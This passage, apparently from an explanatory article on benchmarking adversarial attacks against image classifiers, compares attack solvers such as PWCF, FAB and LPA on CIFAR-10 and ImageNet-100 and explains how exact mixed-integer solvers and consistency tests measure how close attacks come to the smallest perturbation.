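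PWCF took about ten times as long as Auto-PGD on the fixed-limit problem, so the test did not give the two solvers equal computation. On the smallest-noise problem, PWCF was usually faster than FAB. Over 88 CIFAR-10 images, PWCF's noise averaged 12.0 under ℓ1 and 1.00 under ℓ2, compared with 13.9 and 1.02 for FAB. Under ℓ∞ the averages were equal. Except where Auto-PGD had already reached zero, the combined results in the table are lower than either solver's, so each solver succeeded on some images where the other failed.

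### Limits on perceptual distance

PWCF's main advantage is that it works with distances that have no simple projection. Liang and colleagues tested it with a perceptual distance, the ℓ2 distance between the AlexNet network's features for two images. They compared it with three attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues. PPGD linearises the distance and projects, LPA uses a penalty based on a Lagrangian, and Fast-LPA is a quicker variant of LPA.

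All four attacked the 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation images with a distance limit of 0.5. The table shows how often the final image broke the limit and how often an attack succeeded within it.

| Attack | Broke limit, cross-entropy | Succeeded, cross-entropy | Broke limit, score gap | Succeeded, score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 73.8% | 3.5% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| LPA | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% |
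| PPGD | 5.4% | 25.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| PWCF | 0.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 100% |

Fast-LPA is a real example of the problem in the invented table. When it used the score gap as its loss, a tester who did not check the limit could have counted up to 98.4% of its results as successes. A penalty attack can stay within the limit on every image and still succeed on nearly all of them, as LPA did. PPGD also stayed within the limit, but it usually failed to change the label.

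The limit was generous. On 85 images for which Liang and colleagues also looked for the smallest perceptual change, PWCF always found a change well below 0.5. The test therefore shows which attacks can find an allowed solution at all, but it is weaker evidence of how they would compare at a tight limit.

### Exact solvers as a yardstick

AttackBench can only compare attacks with one another. For small networks, mixed-integer programming, a method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, can find the true smallest perturbation. Liang and colleagues note that this method works only for certain kinds of network and some distances.

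Suppose a network uses ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each unit is either on, with output z, or off, with output 0. If z always lies between −M and M, a switch a that must be 0 or 1 can describe the unit's output h with linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ M·a, h ≤ z + M·(1 − a).

These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. Once all the switches are set, the network is linear and the smallest ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbation is easy to compute.

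Take an invented network with one input and two units:

s(δ) = 4 − max(0, δ + 1) − 4·max(0, −δ − 1).

The attacker needs s ≤ 0 and starts at δ = 0, where s is 3. With the first unit on and the second off, s is 3 − δ, so the shortest solution is δ = 3. With the first off and the second on, s is 8 + 4δ, so the shortest solution is δ = −2. The other two settings are possible only at δ = −1, where s is 4, so neither gives a solution. The true minimum length is therefore 2.

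A gradient attack from δ = 0 moves right, because s falls in that direction, and stops at 3, overestimating the distance by 50%. To reach the shorter solution at −2, it would first have to pass δ = −1, where the score is higher than at the start. If every attack in a benchmark moved right, they would all score 100% optimality. Random restarts help because a start drawn uniformly from −3 to 3 has a one-in-three chance of landing left of −1, so five starts have an 87% chance of finding the shorter solution.

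The number of possible settings grows from four for two units to about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 units. Exact solvers avoid trying them all by computing a lower bound on the perturbation's length for a whole group of settings. They discard the group if this bound exceeds the length of a perturbation they have already found. The number of remaining groups can still grow too quickly for large networks. In that case, other methods provide only a lower bound on the length of the smallest perturbation. If the bound is 1.8 and an attack has found a perturbation of length 2, that perturbation is at most 11% longer than the smallest one.

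A consistency test can reveal missed solutions even when the true optimum is unknown. Liang and colleagues used PWCF to find small perturbations for 60 CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 norms. They then ran it on the fixed-limit problem, with each image's limit set to 1.2 times the length already found. This guarantees that an allowed solution exists, but PWCF failed to find one on 13% of the images under ℓ1.5 and 1% under ℓ8. With the limit at 0.8 times the known length, it found a shorter solution on about 2% of the images under ℓ1.5 and 7% under ℓ8. On those images, the first search had returned a perturbation at least 25% longer than necessary.
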